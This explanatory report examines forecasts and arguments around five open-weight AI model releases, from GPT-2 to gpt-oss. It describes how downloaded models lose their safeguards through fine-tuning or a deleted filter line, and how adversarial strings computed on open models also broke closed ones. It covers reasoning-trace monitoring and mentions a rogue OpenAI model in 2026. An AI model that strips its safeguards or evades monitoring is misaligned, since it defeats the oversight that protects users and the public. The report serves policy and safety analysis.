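# Predictions About Landmark AI Model Releases and What Followed

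## Five releases and how they were made

People made public forecasts about what would follow the release of five AI language models. OpenAI released GPT-2 in February 2019 and gpt-oss in August 2025. Meta released LLaMA in 2023 and Llama 3.1 in 2024. DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023, released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Some people forecast harm, such as automated propaganda and fraud, and others forecast gains, such as faster research and a market that a few firms could not dominate. Much of the argument was about what changes once people outside the company can have their own copy of the model.

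### What a copy of a model allows

A large language model is a program that continues text. To build one, a developer runs a very large body of writing through a network of adjustable numbers and keeps changing the numbers until the network predicts the next word well. GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The finished numbers are the model's weights, or parameters, which people often describe as its brains (Goldman, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, 2025). A model's size usually means its number of parameters, so a "7B" model has about 7 billion. Bigger models tend to be more capable, though there are exceptions.

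Weights are ordinary computer files. Shawn Presser, an AI researcher who publishes code as shawwn, put the complete set for all four sizes of LLaMA at 219 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap external drive. Anyone with the files and a powerful enough computer can run the model without asking its developer for anything.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines, and users send and receive text through a website or a programming interface. OpenAI has run GPT-3 and ChatGPT this way, which lets it control applications and filter violent or sexual content (The Decoder, *Meta's LLaMA leak*). The developer can also watch for abuse, close an account, or change the model for everyone at once.

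An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) says that developers can train the model further on their own data and run it wherever they like, without sharing any data with Meta. A hospital might want this for its patient records, but a fraudster might want it too, because Meta would have no data to monitor.

Companies often call such models "open source", but most are less open than the term implies. DeepSeek described R1 as fully open source, yet according to the OSAI Index's *DeepSeek R1* entry, the training data is undocumented, apart from a claim that it comprised 14.8 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) in Chinese and English. Outsiders can therefore run and alter R1 but cannot rebuild it from its original training data.

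People usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. This costs far less than training a model from scratch because the model can already handle language. For example, OpenAI reported in 2019 that GPT-2, after fine-tuning on Amazon reviews, could write new reviews for a chosen star rating and product category.

Fine-tuning also matters for safeguards, the training and filters that developers add so that a model refuses harmful requests. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley gave an example in a letter to Meta for the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). When asked to write a note in which the sender pretends to be someone's son in need of money, ChatGPT refused, but LLaMA, which had few such safeguards, wrote it.

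A closed model is protected partly by the service's filters and account checks, which don't come with downloaded weights. A downloaded model keeps only its trained habit of refusing, and more training can remove it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a study that OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how an attacker could reward the model for complying with unsafe requests until it stopped refusing them. They also acknowledge that a developer has no meaningful way to intervene after releasing the weights.

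A developer also cannot recall the weights once it has published them. It can delete its own copy from the web and threaten people who repost it, but it cannot delete the files from the machines of everyone who has already downloaded them. A licence gives the developer a legal claim against users it can identify, which is some use against a large company but very little against an anonymous criminal. The two senators wrote that open models, once public, "will always be available to bad actors". OpenAI's plan for GPT-2 made use of the fact that a developer can withhold a model and publish it later, but cannot withdraw it after publishing.

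### GPT-2: a release in stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI kept it back, along with the training data and training code, because it feared that people would use large language models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, with 124 million parameters. (OpenAI first gave the smaller sizes as 117M, 345M and 762M and later corrected them to 124M, 355M and 774M, so both sets of figures appear in accounts of the episode.)

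In its February announcement, OpenAI called its decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months, but it did not set out a schedule. It adopted the term "staged release" only in May, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance. It now planned to publish successively larger versions and leave time after each for people to study the effects.

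OpenAI released the 355M version in May 2019. Before releasing it, OpenAI considered how easily people could generate coherent text with each size, how soon other groups might build a comparable model without the original weights, what misuse it could see or infer, and the demand for beneficial uses. It also began sharing the two larger versions privately with partners in AI and security.

In August, OpenAI released the 774M version, which was about half the size of the full model. It also published a template legal agreement for organisations that wanted to share models for non-commercial purposes, and named four research partners. Cornell University was studying how susceptible people are to machine-written disinformation, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was studying how terrorists and extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon was working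 on bias, and the University of Texas at Austin on detection. OpenAI said it would release the full model in a few months unless misuse of the 774M model or a partner's findings gave it reason to stop.

OpenAI released the 1.5B GPT-2 model, including weights and code, in November 2019, nine months after announcing it. By then, other developers had published larger language models. OpenAI kept to its staged release plan anyway, saying the AI community would benefit from a complete test case.

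### LLaMA: a gate that failed

Meta tried to control who received its model rather than release it in stages. On 24 February 2023 it announced LLaMA in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) justified the release on the grounds that researchers without large computing budgets could not study large models, which was holding up work on problems such as bias and misinformation. Meta offered the weights under a non-commercial research licence and said it would consider applications case by case from academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial laboratories.

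According to the instructions on GitHub's *LLaMA* page, applicants for access filled in a Google form and, if Meta approved, received an email with a signed web address for downloading the files. Each successful applicant then had a complete copy, and Meta relied on all of them to keep to the terms.

On Friday 3 March, a week after the announcement, somebody posted a torrent link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Torrents let downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another without a central server. Copies spread quickly, and one user filed a request on Meta's code page asking the company to add the link, as CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported.

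Presser found that the leaker had left in the torrent the personal download address that Meta had sent to the original recipient, and that the address still worked. He published a script that used it to download the files directly from Meta's servers. Meta shut the address off within a couple of hours, by Presser's account, but he had already copied everything to another host, so he pointed the script there.

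Meta did not deny the leak. It told reporters that some people had tried to get around its approval process and that it still thought its approach balanced responsibility with openness. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta also sent copyright takedown requests to sites hosting the weights. The article called this the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

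It is hard to say how carefully Meta vetted applicants. The Decoder cited Reddit users who said the company granted access without asking much, but their comments are weak evidence. In June, Blumenthal and Hawley asked Meta how many researchers it had approved and by what criteria, and argued that it should have expected the model to spread. Stricter vetting would have made a leak less likely, but one dishonest or careless recipient was enough to cause one.

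### Three deliberate open releases

By July 2024 Meta had stopped reserving its models for researchers. On 23 July it released Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, to anyone who accepted its licence. Meta argued that openness would spread the benefits of AI widely and keep a few companies from holding all the power. It called the model the first open one at the frontier, meaning on a level with the most capable systems of the day. The claim was promotional but had some basis. The *Llama 3.1-405B* page from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, places it third of the 67 models tracked at the time of its release.

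Meta wrote the licence itself, and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, displays it with the download. The licence allows free commercial use and modification. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users on the release date had to ask Meta for separate permission, a condition that could apply only to a handful of Meta's largest rivals. Anyone who distributes a product containing the model must display the words "Built with Llama". An acceptable use policy forbids fraud, malware, disinformation, weapons development and many other uses. Users who break the terms can lose the licence and must then delete the files. Meta also lifted an earlier restriction on using the model's output to improve other models.

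On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion at a time, according to TestingCatalog. DeepSeek (2025) claimed that R1 performed on a par with OpenAI's o1, a closed reasoning model. It released R1 under the MIT License, a short standard text that permits nearly any use, including commercial use. The company said it wanted to encourage open exchange and collaborative innovation. It had previously used its own licence, but said in its press release, which appears in English in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, that non-standard licences had taken developers too much effort to understand.

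DeepSeek also published six smaller models that it had made from R1 by distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one. It invited others to distill R1 too, and changed the terms of its paid service to allow this.

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger model has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory; the smaller has 21 billion and needs only 16 gigabytes, within reach of a good laptop. Both carry the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and a usage policy, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI said that open models would help smaller organisations and emerging markets that could not afford or adapt closed ones. It also conceded that adversaries might fine-tune the models for malicious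 purposes. Before release, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model for biology and hacking to see how dangerous it could become, and it cited the results as part of its case for publishing.

The three firms stood to gain different things. Meta earns its money from advertising, not from selling access to models, so it gave up little by giving Llama away, and it said it wanted open models to become the industry standard. DeepSeek did sell access to R1, at $2.19 per million output tokens, and its free weights let any other company offer the same model in competition. That may have been acceptable for a young firm trying to win developers over from OpenAI. OpenAI had the most to protect, and it kept its most advanced systems closed. It presented the larger gpt-oss model as close to o4-mini, one of its smaller closed models, and told customers who wanted images or built-in tools to stay with its paid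 service.

| Release | Decision | Main warning | Main promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February to November 2019 | Staged release, smallest version first | Cheap fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing | Time to study each version before the next |
| LLaMA, February 2023 | Research access by application; leaked after a week | Spam, fraud and malware from a model nobody could monitor | Research by people without large computing budgets |
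| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Open weights under Meta's own licence | Criminals or hostile states stripping the safeguards from a near-frontier model | Open models taking the lead and becoming the standard |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Open weights under the MIT License | Failing American export controls and falling demand for AI chips | A reasoning model equal to o1 that anyone could build on |
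| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Open weights under Apache 2.0, after worst-case testing | Malicious fine-tuning for biological or cyber attacks | Wider access at little added risk |

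## The case for withholding or staging a release

The case for withholding a model usually starts from the fact that a developer cannot undo a release. Opponents mostly accept this. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a paper broadly sympathetic to open models, states that "open release of model weights is irreversible". In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed gpt-oss for more safety tests because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (Gizmodo, 2025).

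The inability to recall a released model isn't enough to justify waiting, since a publisher can't recall every copy of a cookbook either. The case for waiting also depends on people being able to do real harm with the model, the developer's protections failing after release, and someone being able to use the extra time to prepare.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) combined these steps in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They granted that open release had so far done more good than harm for most software and AI, but they thought some highly capable models expected in the near future would be too risky to release, "at least initially".

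### What a developer gives up

If an open model has a fault, its developer can publish a corrected version, but users have to choose to install it. Seger and colleagues point out that the incentives differ from those in ordinary software. A software patch usually protects the person who installs it, while a safety fix for a model often removes one of the model's abilities, so a fraudster would keep the old version.

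Websites that host models can still take down dangerous ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a significant barrier to casual misusers, though not to determined ones.

Some safeguards can be removed from a downloaded model without fine-tuning, because they are not part of the weights. The image generator Stable Diffusion had a safety filter in the code that runs the model, and Seger and colleagues note that a user could remove it by deleting one line. Teaching a model a new dangerous skill is harder, because it takes suitable examples, computing power and some expertise. Running an existing model costs very little. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest version of Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA, cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million to train, but only 0.2 to 6 cents to run on a 750-word prompt.

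*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that by 2026 people had fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The count shows that disabling safeguards is easy, but it doesn't measure any harm people did with the modified models.

Closed models have weak safeguards too, and users often get them to answer forbidden requests. Open weights can make this easier. Seger and colleagues describe how researchers used two open models to compute strings of characters that made a model comply with harmful requests. The same method worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude, so one company's open release can weaken another company's safeguards.

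A sturdier defence is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this prevents harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, although it may also remove some useful abilities. It suits narrow technical subjects such as virology but would do little about fraud, because a model that can write convincing letters can also write fraudulent ones.

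The developer also can no longer monitor its users and, unlike the provider of a closed model, cannot inspect the examples they use for fine-tuning. Many people, often in several countries, share and alter open weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a call for tools to trace harmful models in circulation. Without such tools, a developer learns least about misuse after it has published the weights, when it can no longer stop that misuse.

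### What the extra time is for

In computer security, publishing information often helps defenders. Researchers who find a flaw normally warn the software's maker, wait for a repair and then publish the details. Seger and colleagues ask whether the same holds for AI, using a list of considerations from two other researchers, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe:

- whether attackers or defenders would have obtained the knowledge anyway;
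- how well each side can understand and apply it;
- how many more people will work on defences after publication;
- whether effective fixes exist;
- how hard it is to get those fixes to everyone who needs them.

Software does well on the last two points. A patch usually fixes a vulnerability completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Persuasive lies produced in large volumes have no such fix, and defending against them might require websites to change how they verify accounts, or readers to become more suspicious. Seger and colleagues therefore expect open release of very capable models to favour attackers, but they call this conclusion tentative because the balance will vary with the model and its use.

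OpenAI wanted the GPT-2 delay to give people time for this kind of adjustment. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) hoped that researchers would use the nine months to reduce the risk of misuse and that the public would learn to be a little more distrustful of what it read.

In August 2019 OpenAI cited an experiment by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would, so the 72% figure doesn't describe the model's unedited output.

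Detection was also poor. OpenAI thought a working detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, and existing methods reached only the low to mid 90s in percentage terms. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of human-written posts would flag 50,000 in every million, compared with 1,000 at an error rate of 0.1%.

A delayed release holds back some attackers more than others. Solaiman and colleagues sorted attackers into people with little skill, people who can program well enough to build a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state agencies. They expected staged release to affect mainly the first two. A government could train its own model, so a delay offered less protection against well-funded groups, which were the most able to run a large disinformation campaign.

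Each stage must also last long enough for researchers to learn something from it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) says that substantial research on social effects takes several weeks, months or sometimes years. A leak can cut a stage short. Stability AI first offered its model Stable Diffusion through a hosted service in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

More recent proposals stage the type of access instead of the size of the model. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers first offer a model without its weights, and publish the weights only if no substantial harm emerges over a sufficient period. Seger and colleagues argue that a developer who has to keep adding safeguards during the closed stage should expect misuse after an open release, because users could remove those safeguards.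 A lack of misuse during the closed stage is weaker evidence that an open release would be safe, because monitoring might have prevented the misuse.

A developer can still publish a model after a delay, but it can't undo a release. If the fear behind the delay turns out to be groundless, the developer has lost some months of research and perhaps some customers. Waiting can therefore make sense even when serious harm is unlikely, provided that the harm would be large and the developer expects to learn something that could change its decision. The argument is weaker if a competitor is about to release an equivalent model.

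The case for withholding or staging a release is much stronger for some harms than for others. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses as its central case a model with expert-level knowledge of virology, which might let an untrained person engineer a catastrophic weapon. A single use could be a disaster, so a developer could not learn safely from experience. Spam, by contrast, builds up gradually, and email providers can respond to it. The forecasts about GPT-2 and LLaMA were mostly about harms of this milder kind.

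A developer that considers only marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do, may find each release acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of such releases could raise the total risk substantially.

### The warnings about GPT-2

In its February 2019 post, OpenAI wrote that it could "imagine" people using language models to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive or faked social media posts, spam, and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). It also allowed for uses it could not yet anticipate. It reasoned that people already produced all of this by hand and that language models would make it cheaper.

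OpenAI described what people might do with "systems like GPT-2", but didn't predict what would happen if it published this particular model. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the work, and claimed only that withholding the model would limit how many organisations could do so at first and give the AI community more time to discuss the consequences.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a 2019 reply to an essay that had urged OpenAI to publish it. He wrote that GPT-2 "probably won't break the internet" but could make it much worse. He worried most about astroturfing, or faking public support for a cause. During the American dispute over net neutrality, somebody had submitted large numbers of fake comments to the regulator, but people could recognize them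 because their format was nearly identical. With GPT-2, the same person could have made every comment different at almost no cost.

He doubted that people would simply adapt. Websites could verify every user, but that would end anonymity, and people could still sell their verified accounts. Readers could trust only those they knew, but that would make open forums unworkable. Longer posts would be harder to fake, but few people want to write at length every time they comment.

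Zelikman also expected someone to put a copy of the model online within a few months, and he conceded that governments and large companies, which had the most to gain from it, could build their own. He still argued for withholding it because that would give lawmakers a chance to respond and let the field practise with a fairly harmless model before it had to decide about a dangerous one.

In support, he quoted Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, who had told The Verge that people could now fill Twitter, email and the web with plausible prose that would drown out everything else. Howard was more divided about OpenAI's decision in his own post the day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019).

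Howard endorsed advance warning. He compared an unannounced release to a "zero-day" attack, in which someone exploits a software flaw before defenders know about it, and he did not want AI researchers to treat such releases as normal. He expected the warning to last at least a couple of months, the time he thought another organisation would need to reproduce GPT-2. The model had about ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, which had taken eight graphics chips a month to train, so he assumed 80 chips for a month, at a rental cost of about $50,000, and doubled this to allow for mistakes.

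Howard was undecided about whether OpenAI should publish the model, writing "Frankly, I don't know." He was "sure" that people would use the technology maliciously, and thought that releasing it would make this happen sooner but withholding it would leave fewer defences. The most serious attacker he could think of was a foreign power, which could easily spend $100,000, while many of the people who would have to defend against it could not. Withholding the model might therefore deprive defenders of it without stopping the attacker.

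### The warnings about LLaMA

After LLaMA leaked in March 2023, The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023) quoted a blunter forecast from the cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish: "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts." He called open-sourcing "these models" a terrible idea. His argument depends mostly on personalization, because criminals already sent spam in bulk, but a language model could let them write a different message for each target. Ladish did not explain why they would choose LLaMA over a paid service. CyberScoop was more measured. It considered spam and disinformation "eminently possible" with the model as it stood, but thought that fine-tuning it for other harmful tasks would take a fair amount of skill.

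Three months later Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Meta for the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law. They warned of spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations, harassment and "other wrongdoing and harms". They granted that outsiders can find and fix faults in open models, and that openness could stop a few companies from dominating AI. But they argued that developers could update and control closed models more effectively, "at least at this stage". They also asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through its own service.

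The senators explained more fully than Ladish or OpenAI why open access in particular mattered, arguing that LLaMA significantly raised the sophistication of the models available to the public. They also cited cases in which people had used ChatGPT, a closed model, for malware, phishing and fraud. Those cases made the harms more believable, but they also suggested that a criminal might not need LLaMA.

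| Warning | How much harm | By when | How likely | Did the harm need this model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2019 | "At scale", with no figure | No date | Something it could "imagine" | No, any similar system would do |
| Zelikman in The Gradient, 2019 | Enough fake posts to flood a site like Reddit | No date for the harm; a copy of the model within a few months | No figure | No, he expected others to build one |
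| Howard, February 2019 | Disinformation perhaps greater "by orders of magnitude" | No date, but sooner with a release | "Sure" of some malicious use | No, about $100,000 would recreate it |
| Ladish in The Verge, March 2023 | "Loads" | Soon, by implication | Stated as a certainty | Unclear; he wrote of "these models" |
| Blumenthal and Hawley, June 2023 | No figure | No date | "Easy to imagine" | Partly; they thought open models harder to control |

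A developer can reasonably pause because of a vague warning, but it must also decide when to end the pause, and these warnings offered little help with that. In May 2019 OpenAI listed the factors it was weighing but did not say what level of misuse would make it halt the release. Zelikman said he would probably have supported a delay of a fixed number of months if he had believed that lawmakers and researchers would deal with the problem in that time. He did not, so he preferred that OpenAI not release the model.

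## The case for releasing the weights

Zelikman was answering *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), in which Hugh Zhang, an editor at The Gradient and a Stanford researcher, asked OpenAI to publish GPT-2. Zhang agreed that OpenAI was right to worry about misuse, but he thought withholding the model was unnecessary for safety and would slow research.

Others have since added to his reasons, arguing that outsiders can study and repair a model they can inspect, that free models let more people build things, that a few companies cannot easily control a technology that many people hold, and that defenders gain at least as much from open models as attackers do. Some of these claims could be true and others false. For example, a release might help researchers a great deal but leave the market as concentrated as before.

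### Studying and repairing a model

Meta's main argument for LLaMA was that it would help researchers who could not afford to train a large model. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) trained the largest version on 2,048 data-centre chips for about three weeks. The 13-billion-parameter version could run on a single chip, and it beat GPT-3, a model more than ten times its size, on most of their tests. They expected this smaller version to "help democratize the access and study" of language models.

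Researchers can study a closed model by sending it questions and reading its answers. With the weights, they can also look at the numbers inside the model while it works, change some of them and see what happens. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* adds that companies regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat experiments that used them. Safety filters can also hinder research. One team simulated how people behave online, including toxic posts that most closed models would have suppressed.

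Zhang wanted outsiders to be able to check a developer's claims. He trusted OpenAI's results because of its earlier open releases, but noted that less honest groups would also make impressive claims.

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* (2023) extends the argument from research to safety. It acknowledges that people can abuse open models, but argues that they can abuse proprietary technology too and that public scrutiny makes technology "safer, not more dangerous". More than 1,800 people signed it, including the security expert Bruce Schneier, the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, and staff of Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, three companies with a stake in open models. The statement appeals to past experience but gives no examples.

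Past experience with software may be a poor guide here. A programmer who finds a bug can often correct the faulty line, but a model has no such line, so correcting a bias usually means training the model further. To find out whether a model exaggerates the biases in its training data, researchers also need that data as well as the weights, and open-weight developers often don't release it.

OpenAI made a more specific promise for gpt-oss, which is a reasoning model. Developers can read its written reasoning for signs of deception or misuse. OpenAI's research suggested that this works only if nobody has trained the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, so OpenAI did not do so with gpt-oss and hoped that outsiders would build their own monitoring systems. It also offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new safety problems and said it would publish a report and a set of test cases afterwards.

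### Cheaper access

Zhang attributed part of AI's rapid progress to researchers building on one another's published work. He feared that if OpenAI stopped publishing, others would stop too. He also pointed to what people outside research had made with open code, such as a popular website of invented faces and a computer-generated portrait that sold for nearly half a million dollars.

The potential savings have grown since then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, which a company building on open weights does not have to pay. It can also adapt the model for a language or profession that large developers neglect, or use it without a reliable internet connection. Governments that do not allow certain data to leave the country could run gpt-oss on their own machines. OpenAI named AI Sweden, the telecoms company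 Orange and the data company Snowflake as early partners exploring such uses.

DeepLearning.AI's *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary on the 2023 leak, argued that a failed restriction would hinder conscientious researchers, who would obey Meta's licence, but not bad actors, who would use the leaked files. A Stanford team, for example, had built a model called Alpaca from LLaMA but was holding back the weights while it talked to Meta. This is a good argument for relaxing a licence after a leak, but it has little bearing on whether Meta should have distributed the weights in the first place.

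Large models are expensive to run even when their weights are free. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) observes that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise. The paper gives this as a reason why mainly well-funded attackers could misuse those models, but a rural clinic that wants to use one would need the same resources. The clinic could pay a hosting company to run the model, but it would then have to send patient records outside the clinic. The promise of wide access is therefore more credible for the smaller gpt-oss model, which runs on a laptop, than for Llama 3.1 405B.

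### The Linux comparison

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, alongside Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He predicted that open models would develop in a similar way to Linux, an operating system whose code anyone may read, change and use for free.

Large technology companies once each built their own closed version of Unix, an older operating system, and it was hard to imagine then that any other approach could produce such advanced software. Developers first adopted Linux because it was cheaper and they could change it. According to Zuckerberg, Linux later became more advanced and more secure than any closed Unix, with a wider range of supporting tools, and it now underlies cloud computing and most mobile phones. He believed that AI would develop similarly.

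In 2023, Llama 2 had matched only an older generation of models, but he considered Llama 3 competitive with the most advanced ones in 2024. He expected future Llama models to be the most advanced in the industry starting in 2025. He believed the release of Llama 3.1 would be a turning point when most developers began using mainly open models, and that their use would only grow from there.

The forecast about the most advanced models was only about Meta, while the one about developers covered open models from any company. Developers could therefore move to open models even if Llama fell behind, perhaps because another company's were better. They could also stay with closed models if those were easier to use, even if Llama took the lead.

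Linux improved because thousands of people sent in corrections and additions, which its maintainers combined into one system. Nobody has an equally good way to combine thousands of fine-tuned copies of a model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* mentions early research on merging models, but points out that open developers generally do not see the conversations that closed developers use to improve their products. Volunteers could also keep improving Linux if a corporate sponsor left, whereas Llama depended on Meta continuing to pay because each new generation of a model needs an expensive training run.

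A year later, OpenAI also used the Linux comparison in *Open weights and AI for all* (2025). It attributed Linux's success to many people improving shared tools, and expected developers who built on gpt-oss to benefit from one another's additions in the same way. But it did not predict that open models would overtake closed ones, and thought the world needed both.

### Spreading power

Zuckerberg also made a political argument in his letter, writing that open source would ensure "that power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies" (quoted in LWN's *Zuckerberg: Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, 2024).

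Part of this power is commercial. A business that depends on one supplier's closed model has to accept that supplier's prices and rules, while a business using an open model can run it itself or change hosting companies. The developer of a closed model also has the power to decide what the model may say to every user. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* compares this power to the influence that social media companies have over public discussion. With open weights, a school and a crime novelist can each adapt the same model to their own needs.

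The same paper warns that when many products depend on one model, a single fault can affect all of them. It cites Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that exploited flaws in widely used computer chips. Customising open models might lead to more varied systems, but Tse and colleagues note that a few open models could become the basis of a large share of products and pass on their flaws.

Zuckerberg returned to the subject in a 14-page essay in August 2026. The American Conservative's *Zuckerberg Unveils AI Manifesto, Calls for Openness, Swipes at Rivals* (2026) quotes his warning that if other labs lead, "the balance of power will favor larger institutions over individuals". According to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026), he also objected to the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it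 safe.

That objection has force, since withholding a model leaves its developer as the sole judge of how to use it. But people who hold a copy of today's model have no say over the next one. If the developer stops publishing, their copy slowly becomes outdated, while the developer still has the chips, data and staff to build new models.

OpenAI wrote that AI should be "available to the many and not concentrated in the hands of the few", but it also called AI models a form of soft power and wanted other countries to build on "US-led rails". A ministry in another country that adopted gpt-oss would depend less on OpenAI's service, while American developers would gain influence over the standards it used. OpenAI saw no conflict between these aims, though a government that wanted independence from the United States might see one.

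### Attackers and defenders

Zhang divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, and deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. He argued that society must restrict the destructive kind, because knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it. But he thought deceptive technologies lose most of their power once the public knows what they can do, so he wanted to spread that knowledge as widely as possible.

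Zhang's main example was Photoshop. Stalin had his enemies erased from historical photographs, and it worked because few people then knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop later made such editing easy enough for high-school students. Thirty years after its release, he wrote, society had emerged "relatively unscathed" because everyone knew about Photoshop. He suspected that people would learn to distrust machine-written text in the same way.

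OpenAI hoped its delay would have the same result, but Zhang doubted that an announcement would reach enough people. He wrote that only committed specialists read OpenAI's research blog, while the things people make with open code can reach a much wider audience.

The comparison with Photoshop fits the risk that fake text will persuade people better than the risk that there will be too much of it. In 2019 a forger still had to edit each photograph, whereas the cheap fake comments that Zelikman feared could overwhelm a forum by their number, even if nobody believed them. Readers who learned to distrust every comment would also ignore the real ones.

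Zhang thought GPT-2 was too incoherent to be of direct use to a malicious person. The talking unicorns in OpenAI's showcase story, for example, have one horn in one sentence and four in the next. He later corrected part of this argument, because he had linked to the wrong page of unselected samples and the right ones were much closer in quality to OpenAI's chosen examples. He also accepted that a small delay might be wise for an especially dangerous deceptive technology, but if OpenAI believed GPT-2 was one, he wanted it to commit to a release date.

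Zuckerberg argued in his letter that defenders would have more resources than attackers. A fraudster and a bank might have the same model, but the bank can run it on far more computers. He concluded that governments and large institutions could keep smaller attackers in check as long as everyone had models of a similar generation. He expected hostile states to steal closed models anyway, so keeping models closed would mostly deprive smaller companies and universities of access.

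Defenders may also need a model that will not refuse their requests. Investigating a break-in requires examining malicious code, and a closed service may treat the request as an attack. Business Standard reports that this happened in 2026 to Hugging Face, which used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself against a rogue OpenAI model because closed models restricted cybersecurity work. The case shows that such restrictions can hinder defenders, though providers of closed models could reduce this problem by giving vetted defenders special access.

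The argument is stronger for some harms than for others. In cybersecurity, extra computing power can help a company find and fix flaws in its own software before an attacker finds them. Extra computing power would do much less to protect people from an engineered virus, and Zhang wrote that sufficiently dangerous destructive technologies should never be easily accessible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that, for models not capable enough to be dangerous, the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk.

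### The promises as forecasts

The developers and advocates seldom said how anyone could tell whether they had been right. Their promises can be restated as follows.

| Release | Promise | What someone could check | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Public awareness will weaken deceptive text | Whether people grow more sceptical of machine-written text, and whether fakes do little lasting harm | No date |
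| LLaMA | More researchers will be able to study and improve large models | Whether researchers without large budgets use the weights to reduce bias, toxicity and false statements | No date |
| Llama 3.1 | Llama will be the most advanced model | Whether a Llama model outperforms every closed model on a broad range of tests | Starting in 2025 |
| Llama 3.1 | Most developers will mainly use open models | Whether more than half of developers do most of their AI work with open models | Starting with the July 2024 release |
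| Llama 3.1 | Power will not be concentrated in a few companies | Whether the largest companies' share of AI use falls and customers can easily change suppliers | No date |
| Llama 3.1 | Large institutions will keep small attackers in check | Whether open models help defenders prevent at least as much harm as attackers cause with them | No date |
| gpt-oss | Open models will speed up safety research | Whether outsiders build working monitors or find faults that developers then fix | No date |
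| gpt-oss | Smaller organisations and emerging markets will gain access | Whether they use the model for work they could not afford to do with a closed one | No date |

### Commercial interests

Meta did not sell access to its models, so it had no such sales to lose by releasing the weights. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) reported a common suspicion that Meta had come late to AI and wanted to upset the market by offering a powerful model for free. Zuckerberg was frank about some of his business reasons. Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and he did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed AI in the same way.

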